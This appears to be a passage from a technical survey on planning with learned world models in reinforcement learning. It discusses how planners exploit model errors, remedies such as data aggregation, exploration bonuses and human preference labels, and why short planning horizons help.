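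His first planner was differential dynamic programming, a standard method that improves a whole trajectory at a time. It starts with a trajectory and a simple feedback rule for staying near it. It runs the rule forward through the model to predict the pendulum's motion, then works backward along that motion, using the model's derivatives to estimate how the remaining cost depends on the state at each moment. It uses these estimates to improve the rule, then repeats the process. The planned trajectory always matches the model's predictions exactly.

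This worked with learned parametric models, but it "did not work at all" with nonparametric ones. Atkeson gave three reasons. First, the planner needs a starting trajectory that obeys the model, which is often hard to find. Second, running an inaccurate model forward often makes the predicted states blow up. This can happen even with a good model if the system is unstable and the current rule fails to stabilize it. Third, the backward pass depends on derivatives that are often badly wrong early in learning.

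His second planner was allowed to disobey the model at a price. It treats the planned states x and the planned controls u as separate unknowns and minimizes

C_new = Σ_k [ C(x_k, u_k) + λ |x_{k+1} − f(x_k, u_k)|² ]

where C(x_k, u_k) is the ordinary cost at time step k, f is the learned model, and λ is the penalty for planning a next state other than the one the model predicts. A small λ expresses little confidence in the model and a large one a lot. The ordinary cost was the squared distance between the planned state and the human demonstration, plus the square of the control, which was the acceleration of the hand. The planner described the trajectory by smooth curves with a limited number of adjustable points and never ran the model forward.

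The robot built a model from data collected during its failed imitation and planned a new movement. On the second attempt, it swung the pendulum a little higher. After Atkeson added the new data and replanned, the third attempt succeeded. The robot could repeat the movement reliably, and a separately learned controller then kept the pendulum balanced for several minutes.

Atkeson kept λ constant within each set of trials and used values from 100 to 100,000. The exact value made little difference. Learning failed at λ = 0 because the model then had no influence on the plan. Planning also failed when λ was so high that the plan had to follow the model too strictly.

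A rough calculation shows how much the two ends of this range differ. The swing lasts about two seconds, or about 120 steps at the demonstration's 60 samples a second. If the plan departs from the model by 1/120 of a radian at each step, always in the same direction, the departures add up to about one radian (57 degrees) over the swing. The total penalty is 120 × λ × (1/120)², or λ/120, which is 0.8 at λ = 100 and 833 at λ = 100,000. By comparison, being one radian away from the demonstrated angle adds a penalty of 1 at each step. The planner can therefore move the pendulum far from where the model predicts with almost no penalty at the low weight, but must follow the model closely at the high weight.

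### How far the experiment supports the claim

Atkeson's general explanation was that planners amplify modelling error, and he named two ways this happens. First, the planner exploits any error that lowers the cost of the planned trajectory. Second, some planners use the model's derivatives, which amplifies noise in the same way that small ripples in a network's predictions can reverse its slope.

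The robot results are consistent with this explanation but don't test it very directly. Two of the three reasons for the first planner's failure are numerical: it could not find a starting trajectory, and its predictions blew up. The third concerns noisy derivatives. None involves a planner that found an attractive but false trajectory. The second planner differed from the first in several ways, including how it represented the trajectory and searched for a better one, so its success can't be credited to the looser constraint alone. If strictly obeying the model had hurt performance by letting the planner exploit errors, one might also expect results to get steadily worse as λ rose from 100 to 100,000, but they did not.

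A planner that is allowed to disobey the model can still exploit the model's errors, and it can also produce motions that neither the model nor the real pendulum would. The cost function probably provided much of the protection against both problems, because it tied the plan to a movement that a person had actually performed. Atkeson did not report a comparison between the plan's predicted cost and its actual cost on the robot, which would show exploitation most clearly. His sentence about planners seeking out error is best read as an experienced engineer's diagnosis, supported more by the reasoning behind the optimizer's curse than by this one task.

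But his explanation of why some error is unavoidable is convincing. An accurate model of how the arm turns commanded hand accelerations into actual ones would have 21 inputs, three for each joint. A robot that makes only a few attempts can't collect enough data to fit such a function, even near a successful movement. A planner that learns quickly therefore has to work with a model that is still wrong in many places.

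Both of Atkeson's planners succeeded with parametric models, even though an idealized equation never describes a real arm exactly. This is probably because a parametric model has only a few constants to get wrong, so its errors are similar for neighbouring movements. The nonparametric model, a local regression, fits each region separately from a few noisy points. Its errors therefore vary from place to place, and the planner has many more chances to find one that makes a movement look better than it is. Atkeson considered smoothing the nonparametric model more heavily, which would have made it more like a parametric one, but objected that this gives up part of the benefit of a nonparametric model and ignores some of what the model has learned.

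Parametric models have a different weakness, because more data cannot correct for something the assumed equation leaves out. *Robot learning from demonstration* (Atkeson and Schaal, 1997) reported that both kinds of model could be learned and used on the same swing-up task. It also found it useful to add a component that learned directly from the task, without a model, to compensate for such structural errors and for slow model learning.

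### Were there earlier statements?

Nguyen and Widrow's 1990 truck paper contains no statement like Atkeson's. They trained the controller on the premise that the emulator by then "closely matches the plant dynamics", and left it to future research to prove that the scheme was robust. Towards the end of training, the truck typically docked about 3 percent of a truck length off to the side, with the trailer's angle off by about 7 degrees. These errors were measured on the simulated truck itself, not the emulator, so any faults in the emulator did not badly harm the controller's training.

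Andrew Moore's work at Cambridge and MIT came closer to Atkeson's setting, since it used stored observations and searched a model for good actions. His doctoral thesis, *Efficient memory-based learning for robot control* (1990), presented his method as a way to avoid controllers that become trapped in poor performance. Moore's *Fast, Robust Adaptive Control by Learning only Forward Models* (1991) explained how a controller gets trapped when it uses an inverse model, which maps a desired result directly to an action. If the action produces a quite different result, the robot learns about that result and nothing about the one it wanted, so it makes the same mistake again, a failure closely related to deadlock.

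Moore instead learned only a forward model and searched for an action that the model predicted would give the desired result. If the search ran out of time, the robot tried an experimental action. He expected this method not to get stuck if the model could represent the true function. A real billiards robot that learned this way potted about 70 percent of its shots within 100 attempts, which Moore said was substantially better than he could do himself.

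Moore's robot chooses actions by their predicted results, which exposes it to the model's errors, but it plays each chosen shot at once and stores what happened, so it soon corrects a false prediction. Moore worried about false records, because a memory that keeps everything keeps these too. In a billiards simulation with 5 percent random outliers, one version of his learner averaged 61 successful shots out of the last 100 over ten runs (standard deviation 9). Discarding records that the rest of the memory predicted badly raised the average to 75, also over ten runs (standard deviation 7). Moore did not say that the search itself tended to select bad records.

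Atkeson's warning did not immediately become standard. *Fast Neural Network Emulation and Control of Dynamical Systems* (Grzeszczuk, Terzopoulos and Hinton, 1999) described the NeuroAnimator, a system first published in 1998 that used neural networks to imitate slow physics simulations for computer animation. Its examples included a multi-link pendulum, a truck, a lunar lander and a swimming dolphin. To make an animated model move as the animator wished, the system scored the emulator's predicted motion and adjusted a sequence of controls by back-propagation through the rollout. The emulator therefore supplied both the slopes and the score, unlike the earlier truck emulator.

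Grzeszczuk and colleagues stated that these controllers worked equally well on the original physics-based models, though there were reasons for caution. They required the emulator to be accurate enough for the animation to look right, but an error too small for a viewer to notice may still change which controls score best. To save computation, they also recommended training on the states, forces and controls that typically occur when the physics model is in use, whereas an optimizer may well propose atypical ones.

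Atkeson's is therefore the earliest plain statement in this group of papers, but he may not have been first. Others were working on related problems at the time. Jeff Schneider had published a method for planning with an uncertain model in 1996, and robots evolved in hand-written simulators were already exploiting the simulators' flaws. An earlier statement about learned models could also appear in the longer works of the period. The most likely place is *Making the World Differentiable*, the 1990 technical report that Schmidhuber cited for details of his experiments, because it also covered planning ahead with a learned model. Other possible places are Moore's 248-page thesis and Werbos's writing on model-based control, which dates back to the 1970s.

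## Do new data and exploration remove the errors?

The standard remedy for a wrong model is to fit a model, optimize a controller against it, run the controller in the environment, add the new data to the old, and refit. Atkeson's robot learned to swing up its pendulum after a few rounds of this procedure. *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2012) describes the procedure as common practice among control engineers, in contrast to textbook methods.

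Like Schmidhuber's parallel training, this loop corrects overrated actions but can leave underrated ones uncorrected. Suppose an engineer compares five controllers for the pole, with returns measured in steps out of 200. The numbers are invented. The model is a simple table, so running a controller corrects only the prediction for that controller.

| Controller | True return | First prediction | After running B | After running C | After running A |
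|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 150 | 140 | 140 | 140 | 150 |
| B | 40 | 200 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| C | 120 | 170 | 170 | 120 | 120 |
| D | 180 | 130 | 130 | 130 | 130 |
| E | 90 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The loop stops at A, because A now has the highest prediction and that prediction is correct. Three runs have raised the return of the chosen controller from 40 to 150. The model still overrates E by 10 steps, but this does no harm. The loop never runs D, the best controller, because the model underrates it by 50 steps.

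In this setting the loop always ends with a controller at least as good as the best of the overrated ones. If the loop ran that best overrated controller, the final choice is at least as good. Otherwise, the final choice returns at least as much as the model predicted for that controller, which is more than the controller's true return. Of the 100 pushes discussed earlier, whose true returns and errors both had a standard deviation of 1, about half are overrated. The best of 50 pushes has an average return of about 2.2, so the loop achieves at least that on average. Choosing once from the uncorrected model averages 1.8, and the best of all 100 pushes averages 2.5. The loop needs about six real trials.

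This calculation makes the loop look better than it is. Real trials are noisy, so one run may not be enough to measure how well a controller performs. Refitting a neural network changes its predictions for many actions at once, which may correct predictions for similar actions without a trial or may spoil predictions that were already right. Each correction also requires a failure in the environment. On the cart, the pole just falls, but failures in other systems could be more serious.

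### A blocked path and a new shortcut

Richard Sutton's Dyna systems of 1990 run this loop at every time step. After each real move, the system updates its model, then makes k hypothetical moves inside the model and learns from them as it does from real ones. *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming* describes the first test, a maze of 6 by 9 cells with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal. With k = 100, the system generally found the shortest path by its fourth trip from start to goal. With k = 0, it learned by trial and error alone and took much longer.

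Sutton then compared three systems, with k = 10, on a maze that changed during learning. Dyna-AHC keeps a policy and a separate estimate of how good each cell is. Dyna-Q estimates the discounted reward, Q, that follows each move from each cell, and always takes the move with the highest Q. Dyna-Q+ adds an exploration bonus to Dyna-Q.

In the blocking experiment, a short path was open for the first 1,000 steps. Then a barrier closed it and a longer path opened. Both versions of Dyna-Q found the longer path after about 800 steps, averaged over 50 runs. Until then, the system overestimated the value of the old path and kept walking into the barrier. Each collision corrected the model, and the hypothetical moves then lowered the estimated values of earlier cells.

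Dyna-AHC earned almost nothing more in the 2,000 steps after the block, even though it collided with the same barrier. Sutton did not explain this, but a likely reason is that Dyna-AHC also used its policy to choose its hypothetical moves, while Dyna-Q chose them at random. If the policy strongly favours the old path, the planner will rarely simulate another one, so it can get stuck even when the model is right.

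In the shortcut experiment, only a long path was open for the first 3,000 steps. Then a shortcut opened, and the long path stayed open. Dyna-Q and Dyna-AHC never found the shortcut. Their models still contained a wall where the shortcut now was, so the agents underrated the moves that led there and did not try them. Nothing they experienced on the long path contradicted their models.

Dyna-Q+ did find the shortcut. For each cell x and move a, it counts the steps n since it last made that move in reality, and it uses the rule

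Q(x, a) ← Q(x, a) + β [ r + ε√n + g · V(y) − Q(x, a) ]

Here r is the reward, y is the next cell, V(y) is the value of the best move there, β is a learning rate, and ε sets the size of the bonus. The longer a move goes untried, the more attractive it becomes. The bonus also applies to simulated moves, so planning spreads its effect to distant cells, and the system will cross the maze to test an old wall. Sutton also let the system simulate moves it had never made, assuming they left it in the same cell and earned no reward, so that these moves could receive a bonus too.

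If a test loses d in value, the bonus outweighs that loss after about (d/ε)² steps. For d = 0.05 and ε = 0.001, this is 2,500 steps. In practice a route with several untested moves collects several bonuses, so the test comes sooner. The tests never stop, even in a maze that never changes. During the first 3,000 steps Dyna-Q+ earned reward at a slightly lower rate than the system without the bonus, and Sutton noted that it would eventually do worse in a static environment. He suggested that a further learning process could adjust ε to how fast the environment changes.

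The bonus depends on time rather than evidence of error, so it is fairly imprecise, but it also reaches errors that the controller's own data could never reveal.

### Whose data should the model fit?

A model with limited capacity can't be accurate everywhere, so its training data determine where it is accurate. In pole balancing, for example, random pushes topple the pole quickly, so the data contain few of the states a good controller would spend its time in. Data from the controller itself cover those states well but don't show what other actions would do.

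Ross and Bagnell quantified the cost of the mismatch. They first analysed a method called Batch, which collects state-action pairs from a fixed exploration distribution, fits the best model in some class, and optimizes a controller against it once. Their analysis is agnostic, which means that the true system may lie outside the class, as when an engineer fits a linear model to a helicopter. Let c(π) be the largest ratio, over all states and actions, between how often controller π visits them and how often the exploration data include them. If a state-action pair makes up 10% of what a controller does and 0.1% of the data, c is at least 100. For the learned controller π̂ and any other controller π′,

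Cost(π̂) ≤ Cost(π′) + ε_opt + ½ [c(π̂) + c(π′)] · H · ε

Here ε_opt is how far the optimizer fell short of π′ inside the model, and ε is the model's average prediction error on the exploration distribution. The factor H = g·R/(1 − g)², where R is the range of the per-step cost, converts prediction error into total cost.

The term c(π′) is unavoidable, because no method can compete with a controller that spends its time where there are no data. The problem is c(π̂), which depends on a controller that doesn't exist yet when the engineer collects the data. Ross and Bagnell expected the worst case to be likely in practice. If the model underestimates the cost of a poorly explored region, the optimizer sends the controller there, so the model's error itself makes c(π̂) large. Uniform exploration limits the ratio, but the bound then grows with the number of states and actions.

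Their remedy adapts DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), an algorithm that Ross and others had developed for imitating experts. Each round has four steps.

1. Optimize a controller against the current model.
2. Collect new transitions from the environment, each with probability ½ from the exploration distribution and otherwise from a run of the current controller.
3. Add them to all the data from earlier rounds.
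4. Refit the model to the whole collection.

After N rounds, the engineer keeps the best controller in the sequence. The guarantee becomes

Cost(best) ≤ Cost(π′) + ε_opt + c(π′) · H · (ε_class + ε_regret)

where ε_opt is now an average over the rounds, ε_class is the lowest average error that any single model in the class achieves on all the collected data, and ε_regret is how much worse the successive models did than that one. For suitable fitting methods, ε_regret shrinks to zero as rounds accumulate. The term c(π̂) has gone.

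The even split explains why. Let E_own be the model's average error on the states and actions of the current controller, and E_exp its average error on the exploration distribution. The loss from model error is at most ½H · [E_own + c(π′) · E_exp]. Since c(π′) is at least 1, this is at most c(π′) · H · ½[E_own + E_exp], where ½[E_own + E_exp] is the model's error on the mixed data it trains on. This step doesn't work for Batch, which never measures E_own.

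According to Ross and Bagnell, the guarantee is that either the loop finds a good controller, or no model in the class has a low error on the collected data and the engineer needs a better class. Batch's training error can't show whether the class is good enough, because its model can fit the training data well and still produce a bad controller.

The guarantee assumes that the engineer knows the cost function and can solve the control problem well inside each model. The exploration distribution should also resemble the behaviour of a near-optimal controller, and could come from human demonstrations. Of the five controllers above, the loop would find D only if the exploration data covered what D does. The bound can also be very loose. With g = 0.99 and a cost between 0 and 1 per step, the total cost can't exceed 100, but H is 9,900. If c(π′) is 5, a prediction error of only 0.001 (on a scale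 that runs to 2) allows a loss of about 50. With g = 0.9, the same error allows a loss of 0.45 out of 10.

The experiments are stronger practical evidence for the mixed loop than the bound is. Ross and Bagnell used a simulated helicopter with 21 state variables and 4 controls. The tasks were to hover, with and without a control delay that their linear model could not represent, and to fly a "nose-in funnel", in which the helicopter circles an axis with its nose pointing at it. They explored with small random noise around the desired trajectory, with an expert controller, and with the expert controller plus added noise. Averaged over 20 repetitions, the mixed loop beat Batch with all three exploration distributions. In each hovering task, Batch did well with only one of them, so an engineer using Batch would have had to guess which one.

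They also tested an earlier method by Abbeel and Ng (2005) that uses expert data only in the first round and the controller's own data afterwards. Its performance improved and then reached a plateau, because new data do not help much if they all come from one source. As the controller's own data piled up, the expert data became a small fraction of the total, and a model could fit them badly with little increase in its average error.

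The loop collected 100 transitions per round for hovering, over 50 rounds without delay and 100 with it. For the funnel it collected 500 per round over 100 rounds, or 50,000 in all. The real flying would be longer than these totals suggest, because the algorithm, as Ross and Bagnell state it, requires a run from the start to a random stopping time for each transition from the current controller, and adds only the last step of that run to the data.

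### Exploring on purpose

Often there is no expert to provide an exploration distribution. Sutton's bonus doesn't need an expert, but it requires a counter for every state and action, which is impossible when the push can take any value in a range. Neural network researchers around 1990 therefore looked for exploration rules that a network could learn.

Schmidhuber proposed what he called adaptive randomness as a cure for the deadlock and forgetting that can occur when a model and a controller learn together. The controller has two output units for each action. One gives a mean μ, the other gives a spread σ, and the actual push is

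y = μ + zσ

where z is a random number drawn afresh each time, for example from a standard normal distribution. The learning rule treats z as a constant, so the derivative of the push with respect to a weight w is ∂μ/∂w + z · ∂σ/∂w. If the model's slope implies that a harder push would cause less pain, learning raises μ. It also raises σ if z happened to be positive and lowers σ if z was negative. The controller thus learns how much to experiment as well as what to do.

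This rule reduces randomness when the controller is deadlocked, which is the case it was meant for. A deadlocked controller sits in a valley of predicted pain. Suppose the predicted pain is ½(y − y*)², which is lowest at y*. The slope at the chosen push is y − y*, and the average of z times this slope is σ, which is positive, so learning steadily reduces σ. On a ridge the sign changes and σ grows. While σ is still 0.5, a better push one unit away turns up in about 2% of trials. Once σ has fallen to 0.2, it turns up less than once in three million. In the 1990 paper, Schmidhuber did not compare runs with and without adaptive randomness, so the rule's practical value is hard to judge.

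His other proposal was a curiosity reward, which the controller earns whenever the model's prediction is wrong. Once the model has learned to predict a situation, the reward disappears and the controller moves on to others.

*Learning One Abstract Bit at a Time Through Self-Invented Experiments* (Herrmann, Kirsch and Schmidhuber, 2022) explains that a controller rewarded for the model's prediction errors can earn reward forever from a truly random part of the environment, because the model can never predict it. The paper's example is an agent that gets stuck in front of a television showing white noise. In 1991 Schmidhuber changed the reward to the improvement in the model's predictions. If the error on the television stays at 5 from one round of training to the next, the reward is 0. If the error in an unfamiliar corridor falls from 4 to 2 to 1, the controller earns 2 and then 1. Unlike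 Sutton's bonus, which keeps growing back, this reward runs out once the model has learned what it can. Herrmann and colleagues say it therefore distorts the original task very little.

A controller receives a reward for surprise only after it acts, so to steer towards informative actions it needs an estimate of the model's error beforehand. Thrun and Möller published a method for this in *Active Exploration in Dynamic Environments* (1991). Their system uses gradient descent through a forward model to find an action whose predicted state is close to the goal. A second network, the competence map, takes a state and an action and predicts the size of the forward model's error for that pair, on a scale from 0 to 1.

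After every real step, the competence map trains on the prediction error that the model has just made. It also trains, with a small learning rate, on five randomly generated state-action pairs whose target is 1, the largest possible error. These pairs slowly raise the predicted error everywhere, while real visits lower it again where the model is accurate. A region that the robot has not visited for some time therefore becomes attractive again, much as with Sutton's bonus but without a table.

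The system then minimizes a combined energy

E = (1 − Γ) · E_explore + Γ · E_exploit

E_exploit is the squared distance between the predicted state and the goal, and E_explore is 1 minus the predicted error, so it is lowest where the model is likely to be most wrong. A constant Γ would work badly because the two terms can cancel. For example, if the goal lies to the left and the unknown region to the right, the robot may stay where it is.

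Thrun and Möller therefore let Γ switch. At each step of the action search, they compute

K = Γ · exp(e_exploit) − (1 − Γ) · exp(e_explore)

and set the new Γ to 1/(1 + exp(−cK)), where e_exploit and e_explore are the changes that the action would make to the two energies and c is a positive constant. With c = 5 and both changes at zero, a Γ of 0.6 becomes 0.73, then 0.91, then 0.98. A Γ of 0.4 falls to 0.27, 0.09 and 0.02. The system thus commits to exploring or to pursuing the goal and stays with it. To end an exploration phase with Γ at 0.01, e_exploit must exceed e_explore by about 4.6. An expected collision can do this, and the published trajectories mark points where a predicted collision ended exploration.

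The method was tested on a simulated robot that had to get from a start to a goal in a room with one obstacle. Two equally good paths led around the obstacle. The robot started again after each crash. Model error is given as a percentage of its initial value, and the results are averages over 20 repetitions.

| Exploration method | Attempts | Crashes | Share that crashed | Paths found | Model error |
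|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 10,000 | 9,993 | 99.9% | 0 | 2.5% |
| Pure exploitation | 15,000 | 11,000 | 73% | 1 | 0.7% |
| Directed, with attention switch | 15,000 | 4,000 | 27% | 2 | 0.4% |

Random exploration gave the worst model and the most crashes. The robot hit the obstacle or a wall so often that it saw little of the space beyond, although random actions can in principle reach everything. Random exploration also had 5,000 fewer attempts, which may explain some of the difference in model error. Pure exploitation, which included some randomness at the start, learned a model that was accurate along the one path it found and inaccurate elsewhere. It never discovered the other path, just as the loop above never ran controller D.

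Directed exploration did better on every measure, but it still crashed 4,000 times, too many for a real robot. Thrun and Möller also noted that their method is meant to explore more or less the whole space of states and actions, which in many problems is too large to explore even once. They suggested cutting off exploration in irrelevant regions but did not say how to recognize them. Much of the later work on model error instead keeps the controller out of uncertain regions.

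### Retraining today's world models

Current world models often predict compressed features of camera images, and engineers usually train them on a fixed set of recordings. A planner that searches such a model can still exploit its errors. Sommer and Schilling (2026), in *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models*, trained a neural network to improve action plans by passing gradients through a frozen world model. In one task, a simulated robot arm had to pick up a cube and move it. When they examined the failures, they found that one world model predicted the cube would "magically" attach to the arm even when the grasp missed.

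Sommer and Schilling ran the trained planner in the environment, continued training the world model on the resulting rollouts, including the failures, and then retrained the planner. They repeated this once and kept whichever round did better in validation. The success rate rose from 92.7% to 95.0% with a world model called LeWM and from 85.3% to 93.3% with another called PLDM. Doing nothing succeeds in 56% of the episodes, so these rates overstate how well the planner performs. As a share of the possible improvement over doing nothing, the scores rose from 83.4% to 88.6% with LeWM and from 66.6% to 84.8% with PLDM. The false grasps became much rarer in LeWM. Sommer and Schilling acknowledge that retraining reduces exploitation without eliminating it, and that when it recurs is an open question.

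The loop is ideal for correcting a false grasp because one real attempt exposes the error. It works less well in other cases. In *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning*, Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues (2025) studied a planner that improves a sequence of actions by gradient descent through the model. Gradient descent reduced the distance to the goal predicted by the model, but the distance in the simulator barely improved. A planner using the cross-entropy method (CEM), which samples many action sequences and resamples around the best ones, showed almost no gap between the two distances.

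They tried two ways of retraining the model. In the first, which is closer to Ross and Bagnell's loop, they took the start and end of a recorded run, let the planner find actions between them, executed those actions in the simulator, and added the true states to the training data. In the second, which needs no new runs, they made small changes to the recorded states and actions in the direction that most increases the model's prediction error, then trained the model to still predict the original next state. This makes the model's predictions vary more smoothly with the action. The table gives success rates for an object-pushing task and two navigation tasks.

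| Task | Gradient planner, original model | After retraining on the planner's runs | After training on perturbed data | CEM, original model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PushT | 76% | 76% | 92% | 92% |
| Wall | 80% | 80% | 96% | 82% |
| PointMaze | 68% | 88% | 98% | 92% |

Retraining on the planner's own runs helped in one task out of three and did not close the gap between the distance the model predicted and the distance in the simulator. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that more data alone will not make gradient-based planning work. They argue that the predicted distance, as a function of the actions, is full of local minima, and that the new data barely changed its shape while the perturbed data smoothed it. This fits the older point that an accurate network can still have useless gradients. The comparison covers only gradient-based planners, though, so it is weak evidence against retraining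 for other planners. Retraining also needed a simulator, which Agrawal and colleagues call a major drawback for realistic use.

*AdaJEPA* (2026) describes a planner that makes a few training updates to its world model after each real action, before it plans again. It trains on either the most recent transitions or the ones with the largest prediction errors. The robot collects this data as it performs the task, so no extra trials are needed, but each correction comes only after the robot has acted on the error. Each episode starts again from the same pretrained model. This prevents forgetting from building up, but it also discards the corrections, so the same error has to be corrected again in the next episode.

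One can also keep the same data and change how much each example counts in training. *Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions* (2026), a paper about planning with world models, includes a method that gives more weight to rare combinations of scene and action, then continues training with the weights shifted towards the actions that the planner chooses. This requires no new interaction, but it can't supply information about an action that never occurs in the data. For that, the paper uses the familiar remedy of executing actions, adding the resulting clips, and retraining, with a fixed limit on the number of clips. According to the paper, comparing more candidate actions without better data makes over-optimism more likely, as the earlier calculation for 100 and 1,000 pushes also suggests.

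### Repair without new trials

RENEW, which Bhamidipaty and colleagues proposed in 2026, uses human judgement, whereas all of the methods above either act in the environment or reuse old data. It relies on people being able to see that an object has passed through a wall, even if they couldn't demonstrate the task themselves. An annotator compares two predicted transitions and says which is more physically realistic. The question has to be about realism, because an annotator asked which outcome is better for the task may prefer the shortcut through the wall.

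The method uses the model itself to score each transition. If ℓ₀ and ℓ₁ are the log-probabilities that the model assigns to two transitions, the predicted probability that the annotator prefers the first is 1/(1 + exp(ℓ₁ − ℓ₀)). Training adjusts the model to make the annotator's choices more probable. To make good use of the labels, RENEW trains several models and requests labels mostly for states where they disagree, then measures the disagreement again after each round.

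Unlike the refitting loop, RENEW can improve the model's predictions for actions that the controller doesn't choose. It can therefore correct an underrated action as easily as an overrated one, provided that the models disagree about it.

In the main repair experiment, Bhamidipaty and colleagues trained each model on 500 recorded moves in a maze and then used 1,600 preference labels. They compared RENEW with the same procedure applied to uniformly chosen states. The table shows the percentage of moves the model predicted correctly, averaged over ten repetitions.

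| Maze | Before repair | Uniform questions | RENEW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5 | 83.8 | 89.7 | 96.5 |
| 10 × 10 | 87.6 | 93.2 | 97.2 |
| 15 × 15 | 87.8 | 92.3 | 94.4 |
| 20 × 20 | 87.9 | 93.2 | 94.9 |

RENEW did better at every size, but its lead shrank from 7 points in the smallest maze to under 2 in the largest. The number of labels is also large for such small mazes. A single 10 × 10 layout has at most 400 combinations of cell and move, so 1,600 labels are enough for at least four per combination. In Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, 100,000 labels on uniformly chosen states raised the pretrained model's error from 0.038 to 0.043, while RENEW lowered it to 0.026. Training on uniformly chosen states may overwrite predictions that were already correct.

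The method uses no interaction with the environment, but it needs many labels. When Bhamidipaty and colleagues trained models from scratch, they needed about a million preferences to reach an error comparable to that from 1,000 recorded transitions. Preferences therefore make sense mainly where real transitions are dangerous or impossible to collect. The preferences in these experiments came from a program that compared each option with the true transition and always chose the closer one, whereas human annotators would make mistakes. In two continuous control tasks, MountainCar and Acrobot, RENEW did better than uniform questions only when both methods had few training steps, and it did worse in the setting with the most.

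The experiments measured how accurately the repaired models predict single moves and how much the models still disagree. No experiment trained a controller against a repaired model and compared its predicted return with its true return. In a maze model that gets 97% of moves right, one false gap in a wall can still be enough to change which path the optimizer chooses.

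## Why do short planning horizons help, and what do they cost?

When an engineer can't remove a model's errors, shortening the planning horizon is one way to limit how much the optimizer exploits them. This helps because errors accumulate along a rollout.

Suppose the cart receives a fixed sequence of pushes, and at every step the model adds a new error of 0.1 degrees to the pole's predicted angle, always in the same direction. A pole that leans further falls faster, so each error grows over time. If errors grow by 8% a step, which is about right for a one-metre pole and 50 steps a second, the prediction is off by 1.4 degrees after 10 steps and by more than 50 degrees after 50. Without this growth, it would be off by 1 degree after 10 steps and by 5 degrees after 50.

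The simulation lemma, which Kearns and Singh published in 2002, turns compounding error into a bound on the return. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* uses a sharper version that Lobel and Parr proved in 2024. Let δ be the model's worst one-step error, which is the largest difference, over all states, actions and possible events, between the probabilities that the model and the environment give to the event. If each reward lies between 0 and 1 and h = 1/(1 − g) is the effective horizon, then for every controller

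|J − Ĵ| ≤ h − h/(1 + (h − 1)δ)

We can see why by running the model and the environment side by side, with their random draws paired so that they diverge with probability at most δ at each step. They therefore still match after t steps with probability at least (1 − δ)^t. While they match, they earn the same rewards, and afterwards their rewards differ by at most 1 per step. Summing g^t · [1 − (1 − δ)^t] over all steps gives the bound.

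For small δ, the bound is about h²δ. A longer horizon gives the two runs more chances to diverge and leaves more reward at stake after they do. With δ = 0.01, the gap can reach 0.8 out of a maximum return of 10 at h = 10, and 50 out of 100 at h = 100.

The lemma holds for any controller, but optimization widens the typical gap. Suppose a planner has 10 equally good pushes at every step, and the model's errors in predicting their rewards are independent, with a standard deviation of 1. In a random plan the errors partly cancel, so the total error after four steps has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 2. A planner that maximizes predicted return picks the most overrated push at each step, so its errors are nearly all overestimates. They add up to about 1.5 over one step, 6 over four and 15 over ten.

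### Planning four steps ahead

Thrun, Möller and Linden (1990), in *Planning with an Adaptive World Model*, described a planner with a deliberately short horizon. It starts with a sequence of N actions and feeds them through a chain of N copies of the model, which gives a rollout with a predicted reward at each step. The planner then computes

E = Σ w(t) · (r* − r̂(t))²

where the sum runs over the N steps, r̂(t) is the predicted reward at step t, r* is the desired reward (usually 1), and w(t) is a weight. Gradient descent through the chain changes all N actions a little to reduce E, and the planner repeats this a fixed number of times. The system executes only the first action, observes the real state, and plans again. The rest of the old plan serves as a starting point for the new one. A second network, trained to imitate the planner's results, proposes the missing action.

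Replanning after each action stops errors from accumulating in the environment, because every plan starts from a real state. The system also has no separate controller that could lag behind the model, so any improvement in the model affects the next plan.

In a simulated task, a robot arm had to approach a rolling ball. An arm that minimizes its distance to the ball at every step trails behind it. With a horizon of N = 4, nine rounds of gradient descent and more weight on later distances, the planner found a shorter path to the ball. Thrun and his co-workers then changed the objective so that the arm had to approach from above. Neither network had to be retrained, but the planner needed twice as many rounds of gradient descent.

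They also proposed a rule for how far to look ahead. The planner should stop once the model's current error exceeds the effect of the first action on the predictions. The planner's derivatives already give this effect. For example, if the effect is 0.5 after one step and halves with each further step, and the model's error is 0.1, the planner stops after three steps. Beyond that point, the model's error outweighs any difference made by the first action, which is the only one the planner will carry out.

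The rule makes most sense for systems in which the effect of an action fades, but on the pole the effect grows. Suppose a push changes the angle by 0.5 degrees at first and this effect grows by 8% a step. The effect always stays above the model's one-step error of 0.1 degrees, so the rule never stops the planner, yet the accumulated error in the earlier example overtakes the effect at the seventh step. Thrun and colleagues offered the rule as a heuristic and gave no results for it.

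To balance the pole, Thrun and colleagues also had to train a second model. The reward was binary, so it was flat almost everywhere, and the more accurately the first model learned it, the less gradient it provided. They trained the second model on the same data with weight decay, a penalty on large weights that smooths the function a network learns. They then used the accurate model for predictions and the smooth one for gradients.

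Planning four steps ahead (N = 4), the planner kept the pole up for more than 20,000 steps from most randomly chosen starting positions, while random movements dropped it after about 10 steps on average. Four steps can therefore be enough, but no balancing times were reported for other values of N, so we can't tell whether a longer plan would have done worse. The smooth model probably helped, since its predicted reward can start to fall before failure is within four steps.

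Thrun and colleagues named two limitations of their planner. Gradient descent can get stuck in a local minimum, and the planner ignores any effect of its actions beyond the end of the plan. Letting N vary does not remove the second limitation, because every plan is still finite.

### Less data, shorter horizon

Engineers had long used short horizons to save computation and generally regarded the loss of foresight as the drawback. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, showed that when the model comes from limited data, a shorter horizon can produce a better controller even with unlimited computation.

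They separated two discount factors. One belongs to the task and determines how well a controller really does. The other is a setting of the planner, which finds the best controller for the learned model as if the model were exactly true. Let H be the task's effective horizon and h the planner's. Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1, and that the engineer knows them and has observed each of the S·A pairs of state and action n times. With probability at least 1 − p, the controller's true return falls short of the best possible by at most

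(H − h) + 2h² · √( ln(2·S·A·K/p) / 2n )

The first term is the loss from ignoring the distant future, and it shrinks as h approaches H. The second is the loss from model error, and it grows with h and shrinks with more data.

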